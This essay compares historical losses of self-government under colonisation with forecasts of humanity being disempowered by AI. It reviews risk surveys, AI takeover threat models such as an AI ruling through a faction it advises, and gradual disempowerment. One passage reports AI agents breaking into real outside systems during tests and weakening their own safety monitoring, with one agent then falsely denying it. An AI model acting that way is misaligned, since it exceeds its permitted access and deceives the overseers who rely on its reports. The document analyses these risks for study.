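Hardly anyone died when Hawaii lost its independence, unlike when Bengal and New Zealand lost theirs. The table covers the years in which each place lost most of its self-government, and its death counts include some deaths that the newcomers did not cause.

| | Deaths | Land lost | Self-government lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1893–1898 | None in the overthrow; a few in a royalist rising in 1895 | About 1.8 million acres of royal and government land, 44% of the islands | The monarchy in 1893 and independence in 1898 |
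| Bengal, 1757–1770 | Thousands in battle; 1.2 to 10 million in the famine of 1770 | Little, since most farmers stayed on their fields | Control of the revenue in 1765, and with it the means to raise an army |
| New Zealand, 1840–1891 | About 3,000 in the wars; the Māori population fell by about 36,000, mainly from disease | 83% of the country | Most of it by 1870 |

The Hawaiian land transferred to the United States in 1898 was public, so the transfer did not evict families from their farms. Hawaiians had already lost much of the private land through sales, after mid-century reforms let foreigners buy it. In 1993 Congress apologised for the overthrow and acknowledged that the United States had acquired the public land without the Hawaiian people's consent and without paying them.

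Death tolls are a poor guide to the other losses in this table. Bengal had by far the highest toll and lost the least land. Death tolls are an even poorer guide when forecasters express them as a share of humanity, because small peoples make up so little of it. If every Māori alive in 1840 had died, the toll would have been less than 0.01% of the world's population.

Whether the Bengal famine of 1770 belongs on a list of events that killed at least 1% of humanity depends on which death estimate is used. The world had roughly 800 million people at the time. Hastings's figure of 10 million deaths would be about 1.25% of them, and Datta's 1.2 million would be about 0.15%. Even if Bengal made the list, it would be classified as a famine rather than a conquest.

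### Losses that a death record catches

A record of deaths reflects some of the loss of self-government, because many peoples lost their lives and their independence together. The epidemics that killed most of the inhabitants of the Americas also destroyed their armies and ruling families, and the colonisation of the Americas is one of the largest entries in any list of deaths.

Western Europeans colonised 92 countries, 25 of them in the Americas. If the deaths in the Americas count for all 25, then as a very rough estimate, a list of the very deadliest events would cover about 27% of the colonised countries, although it would show them as one disaster. Including mass deaths under colonial rule elsewhere, such as in the Congo, would raise the share. Counting only deaths within a single decade might lower it, because the losses in the Americas took generations.

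Hawaii is a less clear-cut case if the death count starts earlier. When the first British ships arrived in 1778, the islands probably had 300,000 people or more. By 1890, mainly because of introduced diseases, only about 40,000 people of full or part Hawaiian descent remained, and they were less than half of the population. The kingdom would have been harder to overthrow if Hawaiians had still been a large majority. A count of deaths over the century before the overthrow in 1893 would have shown that Hawaiians were in danger, even though a count for 1893 alone does not.

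A society can also lose many people and still govern itself. The Black Death killed a larger share of humanity than almost anything since, but Europe's kings and city councils mostly stayed in power. A forecaster who used deaths to detect lost self-government would wrongly count the Black Death as a case, as well as missing Hawaii.

### Survival without a future worth having

Philosophers who study the worst possible outcomes have long used definitions that cover more than deaths. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, as summarised in *Extinction of the human species*, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second part can apply even if everyone survives. The first part refers to intelligent life, not humans, so if AI systems killed all humans and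 survived, whether this counted as an existential catastrophe would depend on how desirable the AI systems' future was.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he includes a collapse of civilisation that people never recover from and a dystopia they never escape.

Extinction alone would be a simpler definition, but Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity is bound to die out eventually. Whether extinction is a catastrophe therefore depends on what it prevents, and a permanent loss of power could prevent much of the same future.

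Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers it a catastrophe if nearly all humans permanently lose power without anyone intending it. But he accepts that someone who expects AI systems to create a good future might see a much smaller loss. He also sees a problem with defining humanity's potential by which futures remain open. A totalitarian government could always choose to create a wonderful society, so in a sense that future stays open, however unlikely.

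These definitions concern humanity as a whole, so no colonised people's loss meets them. If they were applied to a single people, the loss would have to be permanent to qualify. Bengal's was not, although it lasted 182 years, from the grant of revenue rights to the East India Company until independence. People living under the Company in 1800 could not have known that foreign rule would end.

### Forecasting questions in 2022 and 2023

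Despite these broader definitions, the best-known forecasts have mostly counted deaths. Karger and colleagues reported on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about nearer events. Hadshar, writing with the institute that ran the tournament, explains that a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000, so an outcome with a few thousand survivors still counted as extinction.

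The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The medians for AI experts were 12% and 3%. Both groups stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the numbers are best read as opinion at that time.

Some of the forecasters' arguments against extinction don't address whether people would lose power. For instance, they argued that millions of people live in remote places and that AI systems would have little reason to put effort into killing them. That is a good reason to expect survivors, but the peoples of the Amazon's remotest forests were also hard to reach, and this did not give them a say in who governed Brazil.

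The following year, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a project that defined existential catastrophe more broadly but still left out a loss of power. The definition covered extinction, as well as a collapse in which either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. By the end of the project, the median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

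The groups' median forecasts were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. Because the researchers changed both the outcomes and the period, it is hard to know which change narrowed the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants by what year they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. These answers are closer to a forecast of disempowerment than any death count is, but not all participants would have seen the outcome as bad. Someone who expected people to willingly hand decisions to trustworthy AI advisers could have given an early date and still been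 optimistic.

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Because the question combined the two outcomes, these numbers don't show how much of the risk was extinction. A researcher who was certain that some humans would survive could give the same answer as one who thought that any disaster would kill everyone.

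Grace and colleagues nevertheless present the results under a heading about human extinction. The 5% is an estimate for either outcome, so readers who quote it as the researchers' estimate of extinction make the same mistake.

The answers also depended on wording. A different group of respondents estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. It should have been no higher, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes. The word "control" may have brought to mind scenarios that respondents to the general question had not considered.

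The table below applies several of these definitions to three imaginary futures. In the second, the survivors' descendants eventually rebuild civilisation. In the third, the economy keeps growing but AI systems make all the important decisions.

| Definition | 15% die within five years, and humanity recovers | All but 4,000 die within five years, and humanity recovers | Nobody dies, but humans never regain power |
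|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 2022 tournament | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extinction, 2022 tournament | No | Yes | No |
| Existential catastrophe, Rosenberg and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Joined question, Grace and colleagues | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | No | No | Yes, on most readings |

### Surveys in 2026

People still confuse extinction with disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people who estimate "p(doom)", the probability of an AI disaster, define doom differently, with some meaning extinction and others including a loss of control over society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This definition also differs from disempowerment, since an AI system that nobody can control may have little power over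 people.

Several groups have kept using the joined question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, far above the AI researchers' 5%, but people who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most.

In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on such risks gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That number does not separate the two outcomes. One attendee, for example, put extinction below 10% but thought that permanent disempowerment had a significant chance, and added that the future might still be good.

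Other researchers have kept the two separate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that still defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if AI progress was slow before 2030, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

The same survey had a question about political power. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on a published index of democracy. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, at least two of the other eight would also count as authoritarian by 2040. Citizens would then lose power to their own rulers rather than to AI, but they could lose it without anyone dying. The question shows that researchers can define such a loss well enough to ask about it.

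MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer to measuring loss of control separately. In it, 272 experts rated 24 risks, including people losing agency by handing decisions to AI, and power becoming concentrated in those who own AI systems. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The experts placed the concentration of power among the five most severe risks, and estimated a more than 10% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 even with practical, affordable precautions.

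These ratings cover only five years, and a catastrophe did not have to be permanent to count, so they do not measure the chance of permanent disempowerment. Because financial damage alone could qualify, a 10% chance of catastrophe is far less alarming here than in a survey that counts only mass deaths.

A more direct way to separate the outcomes is to assume that AI systems have taken power and then estimate how many people die. On that assumption, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and the average death toll at about half of all people. Extinction accounts for half of those expected deaths, and in the other three-quarters of cases about a third of humanity would die on average. The essay calls itself low-effort and its subject very speculative, but its estimates show that a forecaster can expect enormous death tolls and still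 think a takeover would usually leave survivors.

### Is disempowerment too vague to forecast?

Counting deaths is practical for forecasters because they can check whether a population is below 5,000 without a theory of power. A researcher on the 2023 project later explained that the team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but had struggled to find workable criteria for an inescapable dystopia. At the 2026 summit, one respondent wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

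Researchers also mean different things by "disempowerment". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three forms that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems could rule over people, make them less able to get what they want, or become the main influence on humanity's future. A wealthy population with no political power would be disempowered in the third sense but perhaps not in the other two.

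Historians have counted losses of power despite these difficulties. Butcher and Griffiths dated the ends of hundreds of states. Farrell and colleagues measured how much land tribes had lost, and historians can use treaties to date Siam's loss and recovery of control over its tariffs. Researchers disagree about how to code cases such as Afghanistan, but historians also disagree about death tolls, including that of the Bengal famine.

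Forecasters could write similar questions about AI, such as what share of the world's wealth humans will legally own in 2060, or whether an elected government will still be able to shut down any AI system in its territory. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, took a step in this direction by separately estimating how much of humanity's present resources AI might control. Depending on which historical comparisons he used and how he combined them, his estimates for 2070 ranged from 5% to 60%, compared with 0.01% to about 17% for extinction. He calls the exercise rough, and the ranges are wide, but they still differ between the two outcomes.

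Legal authority alone would be a poor measure. A correct forecast in 1764 that Bengal would still have a nawab in 1770 would have been useless. It would have been better to forecast who would collect the taxes. Forecasters therefore need several measures, and at least one should track who controls the money or the armed forces.

Permanence is harder to test, because nobody can observe it by a deadline. Forecasters could instead predict whether humans will regain a lost power within fifty years of losing it. The average colonised country in Ertan and colleagues' data spent 149 years under foreign rule, so its loss of independence would count as lasting under this test, even though it later became independent. That seems acceptable, since most of the people who lost their independence would have died before it returned.

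### What a historical rate could estimate

If losses of self-government can be counted, it is tempting to turn them into a forecast for AI. The counts bear on only part of the calculation. Let G stand for the appearance of a large and lasting gap in power between humans and AI systems, and L for humanity's loss of self-government. Then

P(L) = P(G) × P(L | G) + P(not G) × P(L | not G)

where P(L | G) is the chance of losing self-government if the gap appears. Contact between human societies can help to estimate P(L | G). It cannot help with P(G), which depends on what AI systems become able to do and on how people build and use them. The history of Hawaii before 1778 gave Hawaiians no way to estimate when foreign ships would come.

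The recount in which 102 of 111 non-European countries lost their independence at some point gives a rate of 92%. If, for illustration, P(L | G) is 92% and the second half of the formula is ignored, a 10% chance of a large and lasting gap gives about a 9% chance of losing self-government, and a 50% chance of a gap gives 46%. Someone who quotes 92% as the danger from AI is therefore assuming that the gap is certain.

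The 92% figure is only a rough estimate of P(L | G). It covers nearly five centuries, during which many countries faced repeated attempts at conquest, so the chance of losing in any one decade was much lower. Some of the countries that stayed independent may never have faced a large gap, and leaving those out would raise the rate. Using hindsight to decide which gaps were large, however, would inflate it.

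The 102 losses are also closer to the record of eleven conquerors than to 102 independent events. Eight Western European powers, Russia, Japan and the American settlers of Liberia account for all of them. Britain applied what it learned from one conquest to the next, and used soldiers from places it already ruled.

The rate is lower if only permanent losses count. A crude count might assume that the original peoples of Australia, New Zealand and the 25 colonised countries in the Americas never regained control, and that everyone else did. By that count, 27 of the 102 losses, or 26%, would be permanent so far. The assumption fits some cases poorly, such as Bolivia, where an Indigenous president governed from 2006 to 2019.

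Forecasters have already estimated the consequences of powerful AI separately from the chance that it arrives. Some participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. With this assumption, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. These are still estimates of deaths, but a question about self-government could be conditional in the same way.

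Such a question would address the disagreement between the two sides in the 2023 project, which was about the consequences of very capable AI. Both sides thought AI would probably become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, it would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median in the worried group was 88%. The history of contact is relevant to their disagreement only if capable AI systems would act like newcomers, with aims of their own and the means to keep what they gained.

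## Arguments from contact to AI

AI systems could gain power as conquerors did but treat people differently afterward. Many comparisons between AI and colonial newcomers concern only how power is gained, and some are vaguer. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes a 2024 book in which Henry Kissinger and two co-authors write that AI, like the conquistadors, is arriving to "whispers both of excitement and of mistrust". This comparison describes a mood, so it is hard to test. Other writers claim that a small force can take over a large society, that people lose influence once nobody needs their work, or that a much stronger party will use up what the weaker one lives on. The history of contact is relevant to each of these claims.

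### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests by men who had neither godlike technology nor more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI system would need one or the other to take over the world.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
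|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Aztec Empire, several million people | Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec | Port cities and the empires around them |
| Time taken | Two years to win the capital (1519–1521) | Forty years to full control (1532–1572) | About seven years (1506–1513) |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by 1521 | Some of the Inca generals | Enemies of the ports' rulers |
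| Epidemic | Began partway through | Struck before he arrived | Played no part |

Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and gave orders through him. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting. Officials in both empires were used to obeying one man, so whoever held him could direct much of the state for a time.

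Kokotajlo accepts that ships, horses and steel mattered but doubts that they were enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for decades, while their opponents had no comparable experience.

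Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might not need any new weapons. It could advise one group of people in a struggle against another and end up as the real ruler of the winning side. Competition between AI systems would not necessarily save anyone, since the conquistadors succeeded even though they fought and arrested one another throughout. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. He claims only that such takeovers are occasionally possible.

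The most common objection is that disease explains the conquests. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro's campaign, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited, and epidemics later killed most of the people in both the Inca and Aztec empires. If disease was decisive, the lesson for AI would be about engineered pandemics rather than clever diplomacy. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had ruled through the emperor and been driven out of the city. It also killed Cortés's allies, and the city still had an enormous army when he returned. Before reading further, Kokotajlo recorded forecasts in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, giving 70% to the view that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing Inca numbers and starting the civil war. After reading several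 histories, he kept his original conclusion.

Kokotajlo's reply explains the Spanish victories better than it explains how the Spanish kept what they won. He suggests that disease may have let them betray their allies after Tenochtitlan fell. Albuquerque, the one conqueror whom no epidemic helped, took ports but did not try to conquer the empires.

A different problem is that Cortés relied heavily on local allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his own side. The Tlaxcalans, his main allies, could fairly have described the war as their own victory over an old enemy. Kokotajlo counts these alliances in favour of his argument, because he thinks a capable AI system could also recruit a huge army from among strangers. He finds it harder to explain why no local ruler used the Spanish in the same way and ended up in power. Part of the answer is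 probably that Spain could keep sending people across the Atlantic, while epidemics kept reducing the Tlaxcalan population.

The conquistadors had quite a few failures, though Kokotajlo says they did not have many and so denies that he picked only successes. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 into what is now the southeastern United States in 1539, lost about half of them and conquered nothing. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. In southern Chile, the Mapuche destroyed the Spanish towns in their territory after 1598 and stayed independent until the 1880s.

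The Mapuche had no emperor to kidnap and no central treasury to capture. Small forces did best against states whose people already obeyed a central authority, and the East India Company came to govern Bengal by taking over such a state. Modern societies are also highly centralised, since almost everyone relies on a few payment systems, power grids and cloud computing companies. The failed conquests therefore lower the general odds that a small force succeeds, but they are less reassuring for societies that are centralised, as the Inca Empire was.

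None of the three conquerors set out to exterminate the people he defeated. The Spanish wanted tribute and labour, and Albuquerque wanted control of trade. The cases support the claim that a takeover is possible, but they give little evidence of what a ruler who wanted neither labour nor trade would do next.

### Losing influence without a conquest

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a loss of control without a conqueror. It starts by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without people. Citizens influence these institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but the institutions' need for human work also keeps them tied to human interests. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human work.

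About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and household spending makes up about 70% of the total. Most people have money to spend because someone pays for their work. If AI systems can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human decisions will lose business to firms that don't. Wages will shrink as a share of income, and producers will cater to whoever has the money instead. People might still live well on dividends or state payments while making fewer and fewer of the decisions, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

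States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A ruler who needs tax revenue has a reason to educate people and listen to them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would need its citizens even less. It might still hold elections while its politicians relied on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

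The argument about culture is more speculative. Until now, ideas could spread only through people, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such a belief going after its human believers are gone. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce the same character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

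A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on it just when it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also think the process could end in human extinction, since people need a lot of land and energy to live and might lose the power to secure them.

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* does not depend on colonial history, which the paper mentions only in its example of Indigenous cultures in North America. A closer parallel, which the paper does not use, is New Zealand, where Māori lost bargaining power once settlers no longer needed them for food and transport. But the settlers were a separate people with their own government. In the paper, people lose influence over their own institutions through choices that each seem sensible to the firm or ministry making them.

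### Wanting land and wanting labour

Patrick Wolfe's theory of settler colonialism is also about what happens to people whose work the powerful do not need. David Camfield's *Settler Colonialism and Labour Studies in Canada* (2019) quotes Wolfe's claim that settler colonies were "not primarily established to extract surplus value from indigenous labour". The settlers wanted the land, and the people who owned it were an obstacle to taking it.

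Wolfe's *Land, Labor, and Difference* compares how colonisers used land and labour in the histories of four peoples, including African Americans and Native Americans. Under American law, a child of an enslaved woman was a slave, whoever the father was, which gave the owner another worker. But a child with one Native parent often counted as less Native, which over the generations left fewer people with a claim to land.

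The distinction is useful but not absolute. *World Turned Outside*, a critical article, points out that the theory takes Australia as its main example. Other critics argue that settler colonies have both exploited and displaced Indigenous peoples, sometimes moving from one to the other. Even in Australia, northern cattle stations relied largely on Aboriginal labour well into the twentieth century. Camfield adds that settler colonialism has rarely eliminated a people completely, either physically or culturally.

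Settlers also needed labour, even if it wasn't that of the people whose land they took. Wolfe, in *The Settler Complex*, stresses how much they depended on the work of others. The land they seized often came with crops and orchards that its owners had planted, and planters in the Americas brought enslaved Africans to work it. An economy in which AI did all the work would depend on people less than any settler colony did, because it would need land, energy and minerals but no human labour.

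Lorenzo Veracini thinks something like this has already happened. According to Camfield, he argues that the global economy "is not interested in reproducing us as labour" and therefore treats everyone like Indigenous peoples. Camfield calls this "a colossal act of conceptual inflation", and another critic, Owen Toews, complains that it denies what is specific to Indigenous peoples' struggles. Veracini's claim is hard to defend as a description of the present, because most adults in rich countries still live on wages. But if AI systems replaced nearly all human work, his premise about labour would be true.

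### Work, trade and property

Most conquered peoples who survived did so for several reasons, and their work was usually one of them. The Spanish Crown rewarded its conquerors with grants of labour and tribute from particular towns, and these grants were worthless without inhabitants. Tax revenue also depended on the inhabitants. In Bengal, for example, it came from people who grew crops and wove cloth.

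Being useful protected people only while they were hard to replace. On Hispaniola, colonists forced the Indigenous population to work in mines and fields as it collapsed, then bought enslaved Africans to replace it. This suggests that people would be fairly safe from AI while it still depended on them to mine metals, build chip factories and repair power lines. An AI system that killed the workers who maintained it would soon stop running. That protection would end once robots could do the same jobs, and nobody knows how long that will take.

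Some economists hope that trade would protect people even then. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the stronger party gains by concentrating on the work where its advantage is greatest and leaving the rest to the other. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* accepts the principle but points out that it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a machine could do a worker's daily tasks for 50 cents, including whatever the machine could have earned elsewhere. An employer might still hire the worker, but would pay no more than 50 cents a day. If machines bid up the price of land and energy until a day's food cost $2, the worker would starve despite having a job.

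Horses met a similar fate. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

*Comparative Advantage and AI* raises a more basic objection: the theorem assumes each party can choose to be left alone. It compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out killing the other party and taking their property. In the same discussion, one person says that colonists did not trade much with Native Americans, and another calls this "wildly mistaken". The second is right about the amount. Europeans bought furs and deerskins from Native hunters for more than two centuries, and colonial Charleston alone exported tens of thousands of deerskins a year. But the hunters still lost their land once farming it became more profitable than the trade.

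Property law might protect people better than trade, because owners don't have to work. Someone with shares in an AI company could live on the dividends. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that AI systems would have their own reasons to respect property, since they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. If they took everything that humans owned, their own property would be less secure.

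Colonial history counts against Hanson's argument, though not decisively. European states respected one another's borders in the nineteenth century while dividing Africa among themselves, so powerful parties can keep strict rules among themselves and exclude everyone else. Indigenous people also lost millions of acres legally, through New Zealand's Native Land Court and fee patents in the United States. Laws protected colonised people best where they had some say in them, as in the Gold Coast, where chiefs and lawyers stopped a land bill by appealing to London. The argument therefore depends on whether people would keep enough influence over the courts to stop AI systems, or their owners, from changing the rules.

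### Allies, rivals, habitat and conscience

Conquerors also spared people who fought for them. Tlaxcala kept its own town government and some privileges under Spanish rule, although the Spanish broke many of their promises to it. An AI system that needed human supporters to win power would have a reason to treat them well, at least until it had won. It might continue to treat them well out of gratitude, but the broken promises to Tlaxcala give little reason to count on that.

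Rivalry between empires helped a few peoples keep their independence. Siam survived partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer state to a shared border. If several AI systems or AI-run companies held one another in check, people might similarly survive, but only if at least one of those rivals benefited from their survival. Otherwise, the rivals could agree to divide up what lay between them, as Britain and France did in much of Africa.

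Newcomers also needed a place where human beings could live. They breathed the same air and ate many of the same crops as the people they conquered, so nothing they built made the land uninhabitable. They caused plenty of damage, but a settler who poisoned a river lost a source of drinking water. Machines need electricity and cooling, but not oxygen or topsoil. An industry that machines ran for their own needs could therefore, without harming itself, heat or pollute the planet beyond what people can survive.

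Sharing a habitat with settlers also harmed the colonised. Settlers took the best-watered land because it suited people, so the original owners were often left with the worst. AI systems might compete less for good land and build in deserts or in space instead, but that would help only if they did not eventually compete for the good land as well.

Conscience restrained some newcomers, usually those who lived far from the frontier and did not stand to gain. In 1542 the friar Bartolomé de las Casas and others persuaded the Spanish king to ban the enslavement of Indians and to stop colonists from passing grants of Indian labour to their heirs. Colonists in Peru revolted under Pizarro's brother Gonzalo and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. The king gave up the rule on inheritance but kept the ban on slavery. In 1838 a court in New South Wales sentenced seven colonists to hang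 for their part in killing at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek. The hangings outraged other settlers, and massacres continued.

These restraints worked poorly, but the people they applied to already knew that murder was wrong. An AI system might have a better conscience than a settler, since developers can train it to care about people and test it before release. It might also have no conscience and only have learned to sound as if it had one. Of all the reasons conquered peoples survived, the conscience of the more powerful side is the one developers can influence most directly.

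### The case for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect all these protections to fail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains their book's central claim, that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the reasoning:

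- AI progress will not stop at human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain.
- Superhuman AI systems will very probably pursue goals.
- With anything like current methods, those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
- A superhuman system with the wrong goals would be lethal.

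Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could kill people without hating them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that people might survive by some unlikely route, but compares this to drinking poison and hoping for a miracle cure that might still leave the patient paralysed.

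Their main analogy is with human evolution, but a few contact cases come close to what they describe. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, whom settlers cut off from the coast, had little that Europeans wanted to buy and were never an important source of labour. In Tasmania, colonists wanted the land for sheep and had little use for its inhabitants, most of whom died. Disease and direct violence also killed people in both places, but the peoples who came closest to extinction were those the newcomers needed least.

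The average survival rate of conquered peoples is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because most of those peoples were useful to someone and all of them faced newcomers who needed food.

A better reply is that a very powerful AI system might have to give up almost nothing to keep people alive. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system able to build solar collectors throughout the solar system could leave the Earth alone and lose very little energy. Even a slight concern for people might then be enough. Yudkowsky has answered that billionaires don't give money to strangers merely because they would not miss it. This is true, but many do give to something, and a system that had learned from human writing might care a little about the people who wrote it. This reply also does not cover the early period, when the Earth would be the only source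 of materials within reach.

A review in Lawfare finds the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a misaligned system could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The history of contact helps answer only the second. Kokotajlo's cases make a successful takeover more plausible, but the Aztecs and Incas knew very little about the Spanish beforehand, while people have been writing about AI takeovers for decades.

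### Do AI systems have goals?

Some critics think the analogy fails at the outset. They argue that colonisers wanted land, while an AI system has no desires, no territory and no goal except the one in its instructions, and does nothing until someone prompts it. On this view, the danger is careless use, and a better comparison is with antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which nobody intended to create.

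But an AI system doesn't need to feel hunger to take more than its users meant to give it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* explains instrumental convergence, the idea that computing power, energy and protection from interference help with almost any task, so a capable system has reason to acquire them whatever its goal. The essay cites the East India Company, which set out to make money from trade and ended up with an army and a tax system.

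Some evidence now comes from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued the task. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this could be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

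The critics are right that all these episodes began with a human instruction, and no agent in them was trying to win territory or rule anyone. But the agents crossed boundaries to finish their assigned tasks, and one gave a false account afterwards, which makes it harder to maintain that AI systems only ever do what people want. A much more capable agent with the same habits could do great harm without wanting power. It is still unknown whether such systems will also form lasting aims of their own, and the comparison with conquerors is much stronger if they do.

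### Institutions and the pace of change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast this happens. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow, and they call for stronger institutions and a more resilient society.

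If AI spreads slowly, conquest is a poor model for its effects over the next few decades. A hospital or a court takes years to change how it works, and people can use those years to write laws and notice mistakes. Siam, for example, had nearly forty years to build a modern administration before French gunboats arrived.

But slow change does not always favour the weaker side. About 25 years passed between the Treaty of Waitangi and the loss of the Waikato, and in that time the settlers gained strength faster than Māori did. Kulveit and colleagues also expect slow change through institutions, and they disagree with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about competition. If a ministry or company can keep people in charge without falling far behind its rivals, institutions can slow AI down and shape how people use it. But if rivals that hand over more decisions to AI keep winning, each institution will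 have a reason to follow them, and people will lose influence through the same institutions that should have protected it. The fate of the first large companies to hand most of their management to AI would be good evidence on this.

### Rules that people write

The biggest difference between AI and contact is that people design AI, which gives humanity an advantage that no people in the historical cases had. Developers can, to some degree, shape a model's values, inspect its reasoning and retrain it after a trial, none of which the Aztecs could do with Cortés. Developers also choose the data a model learns from, write the first rules for how it should behave, and can test it under many conditions and refuse to release it. People will also own the first computers it runs on.

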